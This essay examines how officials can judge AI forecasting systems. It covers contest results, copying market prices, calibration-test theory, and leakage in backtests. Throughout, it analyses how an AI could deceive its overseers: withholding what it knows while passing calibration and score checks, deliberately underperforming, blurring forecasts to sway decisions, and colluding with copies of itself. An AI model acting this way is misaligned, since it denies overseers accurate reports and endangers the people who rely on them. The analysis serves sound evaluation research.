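The bots made no visible progress against the professionals in the first four seasons, then closed most of the gap within a year. The further change between spring and summer 2026 is small enough that chance could easily explain it. The summer p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the result is compatible with a true advantage of 6 points for either side.

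Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. By summer only four did, though professionals still took six of the top ten places. In spring the professionals outscored the bot team on 64% of the questions, but when the bot team won, it tended to win by a larger margin.

The Metaculus Cup is a less controlled contest of about fifty questions, in which bots compete with the platform's human users. Humans took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup, and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but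 he likens these placings to exhibition results rather than proof of parity. The autumn Cup ends on 1 January 2027.

A high rank in a large field can also mean little when most entrants skip many of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that one of Metaculus's own simple bots finished 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup. Only 54 entrants had forecast more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among them, which put it in the lower half.

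Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concluded in November that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. The direct comparisons support the claim that they equal top humans better than the claim that they beat them. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI forecasters were still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions. He puts general-purpose models about six months behind the specialised systems, and writes that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress.

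### Objections to the claim of parity

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, responded to the institute within days. In *Not So Fast*, it objected that the institute had compared steadily improving machines with a snapshot of people who had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and Good Judgment cited randomised trials in which teams did better than individuals.

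This is a fair objection to ForecastBench, but it applies less to the Metaculus results, because Metaculus combines fresh human forecasts (though taking the professionals' median is not the same as having them discuss the questions). Good Judgment also said that Metaculus's professionals had led the bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest. That is true of most of the earlier contests, but not of the two held in 2026.

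Good Judgment's second complaint is about the market questions, which the institute values because they often call for judgment about novel, one-off events. The institute's examples included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. But Good Judgment considers these effectively dataset questions, very different from the sparse-data problems its clients bring.

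However, a question that is easy to resolve can still be hard to forecast. Anyone can look up the number of goals afterwards, but forecasting it takes some judgment about injuries, tactics and the draw. A judge needs questions like this, which are hard to forecast but easy to check. The complaint is stronger when it concerns the range of questions tested, since a system could match superforecasters on sport and climate records and still do worse than them on an unfamiliar political crisis.

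The superforecasters and the machines answered different mixes of easy and hard market questions, but this difference moved the superforecasters' expected score by only 0.0006. *The copier line* estimated the effect by reweighting the results according to how uncertain the market was about each question.

### Scoring well by copying the price

The most serious objection for a test of honesty is that a system can do well on market questions by repeating the market price. GPT-4.5 did almost exactly that, which put it ahead of several newer models on those questions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt and typically differed from them by half a percentage point. On 26 of 122 questions, it submitted the price unchanged. Bastani and colleagues reported this themselves in October 2025 and called it a shortcut.

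*The copier line* found that 442 of 527 entries were significantly less accurate than the market, and that none was significantly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. This comparison is slightly harsh, because the benchmark adjusts for difficulty using the price on the day forecasts are due, while entrants saw a price ten days older. Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard (75%) would have scored at least as well by submitting the older price.

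Suppose a prediction market gives a dam a 92% chance of holding, and three systems all report 92%. The first has studied the dam and agrees with the market. The second knows nothing about dams and repeats the market's number. The third has noticed signs of a crack in the sensor data and believes the chance is 60%, but reports 92% to avoid raising an alarm. All three receive the same score whether or not the dam holds.

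Copying the market price can be honest. A system that trusts the market more than its own analysis believes the price, and under a proper score it should report that price. But the score then measures what the traders knew, and it would be the same if the system held any other belief or none. The system that noticed the crack expects copying to add (0.92 − 0.60)², or about 0.10, to its penalty on this question. Averaged over 500 questions, that is about 0.0002, which no judge could detect.

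A tester can withhold the price from the forecaster. The institute has run its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. *The copier line* reports the results on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. The models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, so on these questions they contributed almost nothing of their own. Their scores are weak evidence of how well a system that can search for news would forecast. But such a system can also look up the price, so withholding it from the prompt doesn't guarantee an independent forecast.

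Cassi's system openly uses market prices. When its forecast for a market question differs a lot from the market price, a language model reviews the forecast and may adjust it, which improves the system's score by almost 0.01. Good Judgment objects that nobody has established whether the leading systems forecast independently or just aggregate market prices. It points to a Financial Times backtest in which an AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions at meetings that had already taken place. The AI did about as well as the market, and according to its written reasoning for one meeting, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. But, as *The copier line* cautions, a forecast close to the price does not prove copying, because two good forecasters will often agree.

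In November, Roberts (2026) reported in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* that the startup Samaya's AI beat Wall Street's estimates of company earnings in 40 of 50 cases. Luck would almost never produce that result if each case were an independent coin toss. But companies report earnings above the analysts' consensus more often than below it, so a system could win most such comparisons by adding a little to the consensus.

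A safer method is to credit a system only for improving on the public market price. A system that just copies the price then scores zero, and the judge can look at the questions where the system's forecast differed from it. Those questions are the informative ones, but there may be few of them. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which leaves little room to disagree. Dataset questions help because they have no price to copy, and AI systems have also done best on them. The institute notes that these questions suit language models, since answering them well depends on looking up large amounts of data and working out how often similar things have happened.

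### Judging a system that outscores people

While a system is weaker than the best human forecasters, officials can use the humans' score as a benchmark. If superforecasters score 0.08 and a supposedly brilliant system scores a worse 0.12 on the same questions, the officials can ask why. Once the system also scores 0.08, the benchmark no longer helps, because it shows only that 0.08 is possible, not how much better an honest report could have scored.

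The judge also can't work out the best possible score from the questions, because it depends on the events' true probabilities, which nobody knows. A system that scores 0.08 might be predicting as well as possible, or it might be holding back some of what it knows. The institute says that parity with superforecasters does not mean ForecastBench is "saturated", since AI systems may go on to exceed them.

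Suppose an honest report would have scored 0.06. The system can then give up 0.02 and still match the superforecasters. That is enough to misstate every probability by 14 percentage points. Or it could be honest on 49 questions out of 50 and, on the last, report near-certainty of the opposite of what it believes. The officials would see a system as good as the best humans that sometimes gets a hard question wrong. *Above human level, deliberate underperformance looks the same as difficulty.*

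Other AI models can partly replace the missing benchmark. If several models with the same information score 0.06 and the system under test scores 0.08, where lower is better, the questions were easier than the system's score suggests. This comparison works only if the models get the same prompt and sources, because the software around a model makes a large difference. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good "scaffolding", meaning the searches, prompts and averaging built around a model, improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves.

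Metaculus has compared 65 of its own bots, all using the same prompt. In spring 2026, the bot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came first with an average of 11.3 points, while the one built on the newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.6. The 95% intervals, each based on almost 300 questions, extend about 4 points either side of these scores and overlap widely, so chance is enough to explain the difference. The comparison therefore can't show whether GPT-5.2 was deliberately underperforming by that much.

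Combining models can raise the benchmark. The best single bot that spring scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten leading bots scored around −2. Adding weaker models eventually makes a team worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the top ten. The judge therefore needs a few strong rivals rather than many ordinary ones.

A more sensitive check compares a system with its rivals on each topic. One of the spring questions was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. If OpenAI's models did as well as other companies' models on elections and vehicle sales but worse on questions about OpenAI, a general lack of skill would not explain the gap well. No single question could establish such a pattern, and a tournament contains few questions about any one company.

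Comparing models also fails if they share a weakness. They learn from much of the same text and can read the same market prices, so they may all miss the same evidence. Developers who reward reassuring answers may also give them the same incentive to hide it. The most capable system has no equal to compare it with. If it is the only one that can detect that a dam is about to fail, the other models' forecasts will make its lack of a warning look reasonable.

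## Can an ignorant or dishonest forecaster pass the test?

A judge can check calibration without knowing how good a forecast could have been. But a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a calibration test, and so can one who knows a great deal and conceals part of it.

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives a reason to think the test is fair. It considers a weather forecaster who learns each day's outcome before issuing the next forecast. If the forecaster's probabilities are correct, they will be calibrated in the long run. This also holds if a judge checks only some of the days, such as those that follow rain, as long as the judge decides whether to include each day before seeing its weather. An honest expert will therefore pass the test in the long run.

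Dawid also noted that a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated. A forecaster who doesn't know that frequency can learn it from past days, for example by forecasting (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *r* rainy days out of *n*. These forecasts end up calibrated if the share of rainy days approaches a limit.

Rules like this fail if someone who knows the rule controls the weather. Suppose a rainmaker makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps the day dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. No fixed rule can avoid this, but Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who randomises in the right way can bring its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the weather does.

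### How to be calibrated while knowing nothing

According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the result "cannot be true". The paper was published seven years after it appeared as a technical report. Hart's own short proof models forecasting as a game between a forecaster and a rainmaker.

Each day the rainmaker chooses rain or no rain, and the forecaster announces 0%, 10%, 20% or another multiple of ten. Both remember all previous days, but neither sees the other's choice for the current day before making their own. After a fixed number of days, the calibration error is the average gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days when the forecaster announced it.

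Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, including the odds of any dice the rainmaker rolls. It can then work out each day's chance of rain and round it to the nearest 10%, so it says "70%" only when the chance is between 65% and 75%. Over enough days, luck should add no more than another five points of error, so it will rain on between 60% and 80% of those days, which is within ten points of the forecast.

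So for every strategy of the rainmaker, the forecaster has a good reply. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, which covers finite games between two players who can randomise, implies that the forecaster therefore has a single randomised strategy that does equally well against all of the rainmaker's strategies. This is surprising because such reasoning is usually invalid. As Hart remarks, the fact that every child has a mother doesn't mean that one person is the mother of all children.

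This single strategy works against any rainmaker, so the forecaster can use it without knowing anything about the weather. The guarantee covers every possible sequence of rainy and dry days, so it also holds for real weather, which no opponent chooses. Hart shows that *N*³ days are enough to bring the expected error down to 1/*N*, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of ten percentage points, and a million for one point. His proof shows only that the strategy exists, but other researchers have constructed explicit ones.

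An ignorant forecaster is still worse at discrimination, the ability to tell when an event will happen from when it won't, which calibration doesn't measure. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days gets a Brier score of 0, the best possible, while one who always says 50% gets 0.25, although both are perfectly calibrated.

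### Why a stricter test does not solve the problem

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that the problem is not specific to calibration but affects any test that passes or fails a forecaster based on the forecasts and the outcomes. If a forecaster who reports the true probabilities is likely to pass, then an ignorant forecaster can randomise its forecasts in a way that makes it almost as likely to pass on every sequence of outcomes.

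The proof uses the minimax theorem again, with the chance of passing in place of the calibration error. If the forecaster knew how the outcomes arose, it could report the true probabilities and pass with, say, 95% probability. The theorem then implies that some randomised strategy passes with nearly 95% probability however the outcomes arise.

This argument requires a test that uses only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes that actually happened, and that reaches its verdict after a finite number of periods. Shmaya later proved that the result holds even with infinite data. The test must also be fair to a truthful expert whatever process generates the events, so the judge can't assume anything about that process. The forecaster has to know the test, but choosing one at random doesn't help the judge much. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, show that a forecaster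 who knows the odds of each test being chosen can still be confident of passing.

If the judge sets a pass mark, such as an average Brier score below 0.1, an ignorant forecaster can't guarantee passing, but a truthful expert can fail too. A perfectly informed forecaster of fair coin tosses, for example, scores 0.25. A judge who sets a pass mark is therefore assuming that the events are predictable enough for an informed forecaster to meet it. When the system knows more than the judge, the judge doesn't know whether that assumption is true.

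Few real forecasters are likely to cheat in this way. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) point out in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* that the impossibility theorems prove such strategies exist without showing how to construct them. Olszewski and Sandroni also cite a test by Fortnow and Vohra that takes a great deal of computation to cheat. The results matter mainly because passing a test does not prove knowledge if a forecaster with no knowledge could also have passed.

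### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can fail

One way around Sandroni's result is to require the expert to hand over a complete theory on the first day, instead of only making daily forecasts. The theory gives the probability of rain after every possible history of the weather, including histories that never happen. Over 30 days there are about a billion possible histories. Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, designed the first test of this kind that accepts the truth and that no randomising charlatan can be sure of passing. Their proof relied on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about the sizes of infinite sets that can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics. Olszewski and Sandroni obtained such a test without that assumption.

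Their test works roughly as follows. The judge lists weather sequences in advance, such as "dry for ever" and "rain on the first day, then dry for ever". For each sequence, the judge finds a day late enough that the theory gives only a tiny chance to the weather following the sequence until then and departing from it later. If the weather does exactly that, the judge rejects the theory. The judge can choose the tiny chances so that they add up to less than 1%, so the judge rejects a true theory less than 1% of the time. Picking a theory at random doesn't protect a charlatan, because the weather could follow a listed sequence for so long before departing from it that the judge would reject almost any theory the charlatan might have picked.

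A judge could run a version of this test that can reject a theory in finite time but can never finally accept one. AI makes the first step easier, since a judge could keep a frozen copy of a model and ask it for forecasts under invented histories. But the guarantee is weak, because the set of sequences on which the charlatan fails is "large" in a topological sense, which doesn't mean that the sequences are likely. By the same standard, the set of infinite coin-toss sequences in which the share of heads approaches one half is "small", even though a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that a charlatan would probably fail, and they stop short of recommending the test.

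A judge can make the test harder for an ignorant forecaster to pass by assuming something about the events. Suppose the judge knows that the events are like tosses of one biased coin. The forecaster must name the bias in advance, and the judge then checks how often the coin comes up heads. An ignorant forecaster would have to guess the bias. But this only works if a true expert knows the bias. Sandroni and Shmaya show that if the judge must also be fair to experts who honestly say that the coin came from a bag of coins with different biases, an ignorant forecaster can again pass any test of finite length. Sandroni's argument applies whenever the judge has to accept blends of acceptable theories and the set of theories is closed in a technical sense.

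Asking all the questions at once, as ForecastBench does, is a simple precaution based on the same idea. It prevents a charlatan from adjusting its forecasts as outcomes come in. If the events are independent, a truthful expert will probably be calibrated. The charlatan must answer without knowing whether most of the events will happen or most won't, and no set of answers is calibrated in both cases. But the outcomes of real questions are often related, and a charlatan who knows from earlier rounds that about 40% of the answers are "yes" can say 40% every time.

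Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, propose a test that officials could realistically use. The expert names a date by which it will have learned enough to predict future frequencies precisely. It might promise, for example, to know by 1 March how often a certain type of valve fails, to within one percentage point. An expert that knows the process passes, and an uninformed one can't manipulate the test. The test works only if the events follow a pattern that can be learned from data, as those in standard statistical models do.

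### Comparing rivals and offering contracts

Finding out which of two forecasters is better is often easier than finding out whether either is any good. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) scores each forecaster by multiplying together the probabilities it gave to what actually happened. Suppose it rains on five days out of ten. A forecaster who said 60% every day scores 0.6⁵ × 0.4⁵, or about 0.0008, and one who said 10% every day scores about 0.000006. The first has 99% of the sum of the two scores, so the judge should strongly prefer it. If the true chance of rain was 50%, both were wrong, and the comparison doesn't reveal that.

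In 2008, Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed in *Comparative testing of experts* that a related test can identify, within a fixed time and to any desired precision, which of two experts is informed, unless the uninformed expert's forecasts happen to be close to the informed one's, in which case choosing wrongly does little harm. However, they assume that one of the two is informed. Olszewski and Sandroni proved in a separate paper that, without this assumption, two ignorant experts can each pass a comparative test.

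The rivals also have to submit their forecasts without seeing each other's. Hart mentions a procedure called "calibeating", which takes another forecaster's predictions and is guaranteed to improve on their Brier score by the amount of their calibration error. Someone with no knowledge of the weather could use it to beat a badly calibrated expert.

Feinberg and Stewart's "cross-calibration" test checks how often it rains for each combination of forecasts, such as 70% from one expert and 40% from the other. A truthful expert passes whatever the others do. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Strähl and Ziegel, 2015) turned the idea into usable statistical tests and applied them to the Bank of England's inflation forecasts. A judge could therefore run the test today but would need a lot of data, since two forecasters who use multiples of 10% can produce 121 combinations and three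 can produce 1,331.

Another approach is to offer experts a contract that only the informed would accept. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) proposes paying each expert the amount by which its Brier score beats its rival's, plus a small bonus. A truthful, informed expert expects to earn at least the bonus, whatever the rival does. An uninformed expert might face an informed rival and lose money. This works even with a single question, but it assumes that uninformed experts refuse any contract that would lose money in the worst case, whereas an AI company that sincerely overrates its product would accept this one.

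*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) uses a less pessimistic model. They find that if experts have only their existing knowledge, a contract that every expert would accept will also attract every charlatan. If experts can learn more before predicting, a contract can deter charlatans and still attract experts. Suppose a new type of spillway gate either works three times in four or jams three times in four, and nobody knows which. Officials pay a consultant $45 to name the less likely result of the next opening, and the consultant owes them $100 if that result occurs. A charlatan who considers both results equally likely expects to lose $5 and refuses. An expert can first run a trial opening and name the opposite of what happened. This lowers the chance of the penalty to 3 in 8, so the expert expects to earn $7.50 before the cost of the trial.

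A charlatan who feels sure that the gate is the good type would still accept, since it expects to pay the penalty only a quarter of the time and to earn $20. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract that suits every expert can deter charlatans under every belief they might hold. Contracts like this one do deter people who recognize their own ignorance.

### The informed forecaster who misleads

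Officials who use a very capable AI system have more reason to worry that it will hide what it knows than that it knows too little. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2026) study an expert who knows the true probabilities, cares what its audience does, and has to pass a calibration test. In their example, the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.8. A truthful forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and a 20% chance after a dry one. In the long run, half the days are rainy.

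The expert could instead say only 60% or 40%. On days when the true chance of rain is 80%, it says 60% two-thirds of the time and 40% otherwise. On days when the true chance is 20%, it does the reverse. The chance of rain when it says 60% is then 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so it is perfectly calibrated. In Jain and Perchet's ten-day record, it rains on three of the five days given 60% and two of the five given 40%. These coarse forecasts pass the test, as do the truthful ones, but a forecaster who exaggerates to 100% and 0% fails.

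Jain and Perchet prove that this kind of blurring is all that calibration allows. For events with stable long-run behaviour, a calibrated expert's forecasts are always a "mean-preserving contraction" of the truthful ones. The expert can mix cases with different true probabilities and report their average, but can't make the forecasts more extreme than the truth or shift their overall average. A system that always understates the risk of flooding will therefore eventually fail. Conversely, every contraction that uses a finite number of different forecasts results from some calibrated strategy.

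Blurring can be very useful to a forecaster with an interest in the decision. Suppose officials keep the road below the dam open only when the forecast chance of rain is 40% or less, and the dam's operator has built a forecasting system whose goal is to keep the road open as often as possible. The true chance of rain is 20% on half the days and 80% on the other half, so truthful forecasts would open the road on half the days. But the system can report 40% on all the 20% days and half of the 80% days, and report 80% on the rest. The days given 40% contain two low-risk days for every high-risk one, so it rains on 40% of them, matching the forecast. The road is open on 75% of days, and on a third of those the true chance of rain is 80%.

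| Forecaster | Forecasts it gives | Expected Brier score | Days the road is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 20% or 80% | 0.16 | 50% |
| Blurs to keep the road open | 40% or 80% | 0.22 | 75% |
| Blurs as in the rain example | 40% or 60% | 0.24 | 50% |
| Knows only the long-run average | 50% | 0.25 | 0% |

All four forecasters are calibrated. The ignorant one gains nothing from its good record, while the informed one can use its knowledge to keep the road open. Jain and Perchet likewise conclude that an informed expert can gain more from strategic forecasting than an uninformed one.

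The system could also achieve at most 75% if it committed in advance to a rule for what it would say in each situation and its audience knew the rule. Economists who study persuasion usually assume such a commitment. Without it, the audience would have reason to distrust what it hears. Jain and Perchet prove that an expert who faces a calibration test can gain exactly as much as one who makes this commitment. Calibration can replace the commitment because it ensures that it rains on 40% of the days given a 40% forecast. Jain and Perchet assume that officials take calibrated forecasts at face value and that the penalty for failing the test is large enough to deter the expert from failing.

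A forecaster may misreport its beliefs without a sinister motive. In another of their examples, a financial platform knows whether the market's chance of rising is 95% or 5% but tells its users 85% or 15% respectively, because less certain users spend longer on the platform. This is still dishonest under the narrow definition of honesty.

### Why the score does not settle it

A proper score penalizes the blurring. In the rain example, the truthful forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the coarse ones have 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the judge had the truthful forecasts for comparison, the gap would reach two standard errors after about 34 days, but the judge has only the coarse forecasts and their score.

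In this example the judge could work out that a better score was attainable, because yesterday's weather is public. Under Dawid's theorem, the judge can check just the days that follow rain on their own. It rains on 80% of those days, but the coarse forecasts for them average 53%. The judge can therefore easily catch a coarse forecast when it omits information the judge also has.

Suppose instead that the 80% and 20% come from a sensor that only the system can read. An honest system with a worse sensor, which gives the wrong reading one time in three, would correctly believe and report a 60% or 40% chance of rain. Its forecasts would match the outcomes exactly as often as those of the dishonest system with the good sensor. No test that uses only the forecasts and the outcomes can distinguish a system that withholds what it knows from one that never knew it. The judge would also have to find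 out what the system's sensor can do.

If the officials reward the system only for its Brier score, saying 40% on a day when the true chance of rain is 80% adds (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.16 to its expected penalty. The system will still say 40% whenever it values an open road more than avoiding that penalty. If it must also stay calibrated, it has to say 40% on two low-risk days for every high-risk day it disguises, which adds another 0.04 to the penalty for each low-risk day. The total penalty for each deception rises to 0.24, so a judge does better with both tests than with either alone. Jain and Perchet leave open the general question of which tests make truthful forecasting the expert's best strategy.

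An expert can gain more from an audience that learns from experience than from one that tests calibration. Jain and Perchet describe an audience that responds to each forecast with whatever action has worked best after that forecast in the past. In one game, the expert uses its two forecasts consistently for the first half and then swaps their meanings. The audience is slow to notice because it goes by its whole history. The expert's average payoff rises to about 2.5, while the most it could get under a calibration test is 2. An audience that gave more weight to recent results would presumably notice sooner.

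### What several informed forecasters add

Several blurred forecasts can reveal more together than any of them does alone. Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, give an example with two calibrated experts and a period divided into thirds:

| | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 says | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Expert 2 says | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
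| Actual chance of rain | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

A judge who is confident that both experts are calibrated can work out the bottom row from the other two without seeing the weather. Expert 2 is calibrated, so it rains on two thirds of the days in the first third of the period. Expert 1 is calibrated, so it rains on one third of the days in the first two thirds combined, which is possible only if it never rains in the middle third. Each expert alone has an expected Brier score of 0.22, and the combination has 0.15.

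Usually the forecasts leave several possibilities open. Guo and colleagues then calculate the decision rule with the best guaranteed result across all of them. If the forecasts are exactly calibrated, this rule never does worse than following the best single expert.

The same approach works against blurring. Suppose several systems can read the good sensor and each independently randomises between 60% and 40%, as in the rain example. When two of them both forecast 60%, the chance of rain is 68%. A judge who learns this from past outcomes can get an expected Brier score of 0.232 from two such systems and 0.198 from nine, and the score approaches 0.16 as more systems are added. The judge recovers much of the hidden information but still can't tell which systems, if any, were hiding it, because nine honest systems with separate, unreliable sensors would produce the same pattern. If the judge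 knows that all nine received the same data, their random disagreements are suspicious.

Collusion would defeat all of these methods. If the systems give identical forecasts every day, nine forecasts contain no more information than one. A cross-calibration test becomes an ordinary calibration test, and a comparison of rivals ends in a tie. The contract that pays a bonus for beating a rival fails too. Barreras and Riascos acknowledge that even uninformed experts can always collect the bonus by giving identical forecasts. AI systems might not need to communicate to do this, since copies of one model that use the same random numbers would give the same answers.

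One truthful rival with the same sensor is enough to break the agreement. It would score 0.16 against the others' 0.24, and the judge would have good evidence of the difference in about a month. A system that cares mainly about its own score therefore has a reason to forecast truthfully, but one that cares more about keeping the road open does not.

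## How long must the judge wait, and what can replace waiting?

A judge can score a forecast only after the outcome is known, and the outcomes that matter most to officials can take years. Suppose that in January 2027 officials start using a new AI system and ask how likely each of 100 ageing dams is to fail within ten years. The system estimates a 20% chance for every dam but reports 5%. The officials rely on the forecast to set their repair budget that spring. In January 2028, nine years before the forecast period ends, the developer replaces the system with a newer one.

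If the yearly risk stays constant and the dams fail independently, the system's real belief implies about two failures in the first year, while its report implies one every two years. Even if the belief is right, there is a 35% chance that at most one dam fails while the system is in service, as the false report would lead the officials to expect. By 2037 about 20 dams will have failed instead of the 5 implied by the report, and the misreport will be obvious. But by then ten years will have passed since the officials spent the money, and nine since the system went out of use.

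The system in use in 2037 will have at most a year of its own results. Officials could judge it by its predecessors, in effect treating the developer as the forecaster. That is reasonable if the developer trains every model in much the same way, but new models are often trained with new methods, and outsiders can't tell whether a change has affected honesty.

Model turnover can also be much faster than this. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) wrote questions in autumn 2025 that were all due to resolve by the end of December. Google released Gemini 3 Pro before the end of the year, and it beat the four older models in the comparison. Long-range questions resolve slowly. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest about long-run dangers, only 38 of 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025.

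Long-range questions that resolve early are not a fair sample. "Will this dam fail by 2037?" can resolve early only if the dam fails. If a judge scored only the questions settled by January 2028, every dam in the sample would have failed, and the judge might conclude that even a 20% forecast of failure was far too low.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Judges can score short-run questions strictly, but the questions most relevant to policy may take decades to resolve.

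### Many short questions

The simplest substitute for waiting ten years is to ask many questions that resolve within months. This used to take a lot of labour, because someone had to word each question precisely and later find out what had happened. Bosse and colleagues gave both jobs to AI agents that search the web. The agents drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 news articles and company revenue forecasts. Other agents rated the drafts and kept only those with top marks for quality, clarity and ease of resolution. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, such as whether Bulgaria would have received at least eight new F-16 fighters by the end of the year.

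Three agents built on Gemini 3 Pro then looked up each answer, and a fourth, built on Claude Opus 4.5, settled any disagreements. A human expert checked 100 of the results and found four errors, from which Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The expert also found that three of the 100 questions had no valid answer, which implies that about 96% of the questions were sound. Metaculus, where people write the questions, has historically cancelled about 8% of them. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the study's questions rejected 12 as flawed and called another 25 trivial or uninteresting.

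Resolving a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, so the full set would have taken a person about 325 hours. The questions also measure skill, with Brier scores (lower is better) ranging from 0.179 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest model, to 0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro.

The main benefit for a test of honesty is the number of questions. A set of 1,499 questions that resolve within three months is in the range needed to detect a system that says 75% when it believes 70%. That range assumes the questions are independent, but 121 of these were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza and 61 were about Iran's nuclear programme.

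Related questions can even favour a dishonest forecaster. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that forecasts the politics of 2025 before the 2024 US presidential election, with the race at 50–50. Suppose each of 100 questions will resolve as "yes" if one candidate wins and "no" if the other does. An honest system says 50% throughout and scores 0.25. A system that pretends to be certain of the winner scores either 0 or 1. Its expected score of 0.5 is twice as bad, but it has an even chance of ranking first. The judge can counter this by testing over several separate periods. Over four such elections, the dishonest system would have to guess right every time to beat the honest one, a 1 in 16 chance.

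Automatic resolution also makes some kinds of error more likely than others. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they found no reports of the additions and assumed there hadn't been any. If agents often miss obscure events, a system scores best by predicting their mistakes.

A good record on such questions is evidence that the system was honest about fighter deliveries and sanctions lists. It may have had no reason to lie about those, but it did have a reason to lie about the dams.

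### Asking about the past

Backtesting removes the wait. The judge takes a model whose training data end in January 2025, asks it about events from later that year, and scores the answers the same afternoon. The scores apply to the model in use today, but the test works only if the model doesn't already know what happened.

Sometimes the choice of question reveals the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a judge in 2025 reusing a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a yes could not yet be confirmed, and if the question has already resolved, the answer must be no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers in a similar way. The judge can avoid this by using only questions for which any of the possible answers could have been confirmed by now.

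A model may also have learned the outcome in training, since the cutoff dates that developers publish are only approximate. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for one version of GPT-4o, and when asked, the model replied that it had no information about later events. But when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi to 15 November. The date may have been a guess, because the press was already discussing a possible meeting in October. If the meeting was in its training data, the model's first answer was false, and a judge who trusted that answer would have used questions the model could answer from memory.

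Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date does not work well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only what they could have known before January 2023. The models did much better on questions that had resolved before their training data ended than on later ones, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. Question difficulty alone does not explain the difference. On the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions that neither could have seen, their scores were close.

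The models' written reasoning gave little sign of this. Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the written reasoning contained nothing from after the date they had been given, yet these models benefited more from leaked knowledge than the others. Li and colleagues describe them as appearing to comply without doing so. This need not be deliberate, since a model may be unable to tell which of its guesses draw on knowledge of later events. Either way, the judge can't rely on the reasoning to show that a forecast was made without leaked knowledge.

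Even a partial memory of the outcome can improve a score a lot. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models leakage as a pull from the honest forecast towards the actual outcome. If the honest forecast is 40% and the event happens, the Brier penalty is 0.36. A pull halfway to the outcome raises the forecast to 70% and cuts the penalty to 0.09. This is three quarters of the improvement that a perfect memory would give, because the penalty is the square of the error, and halving the error divides its square by four.

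Zhang and Stadie show that a common test for leakage, checking whether a model scores better on events from before its cutoff than on events from after it, is uninformative. They tested five leading models only on events from after the models' cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the older half. Models legitimately know more about the period just after their training ends than about later periods, so some decline is normal even without leakage. To detect leakage, the judge needs outside information, such as results from a similar model that can't have seen the outcomes, or an exactly known cutoff at which to look for a sudden jump in the error. Using such methods on five models that had looked suspicious, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested.

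### Searching the web as it was

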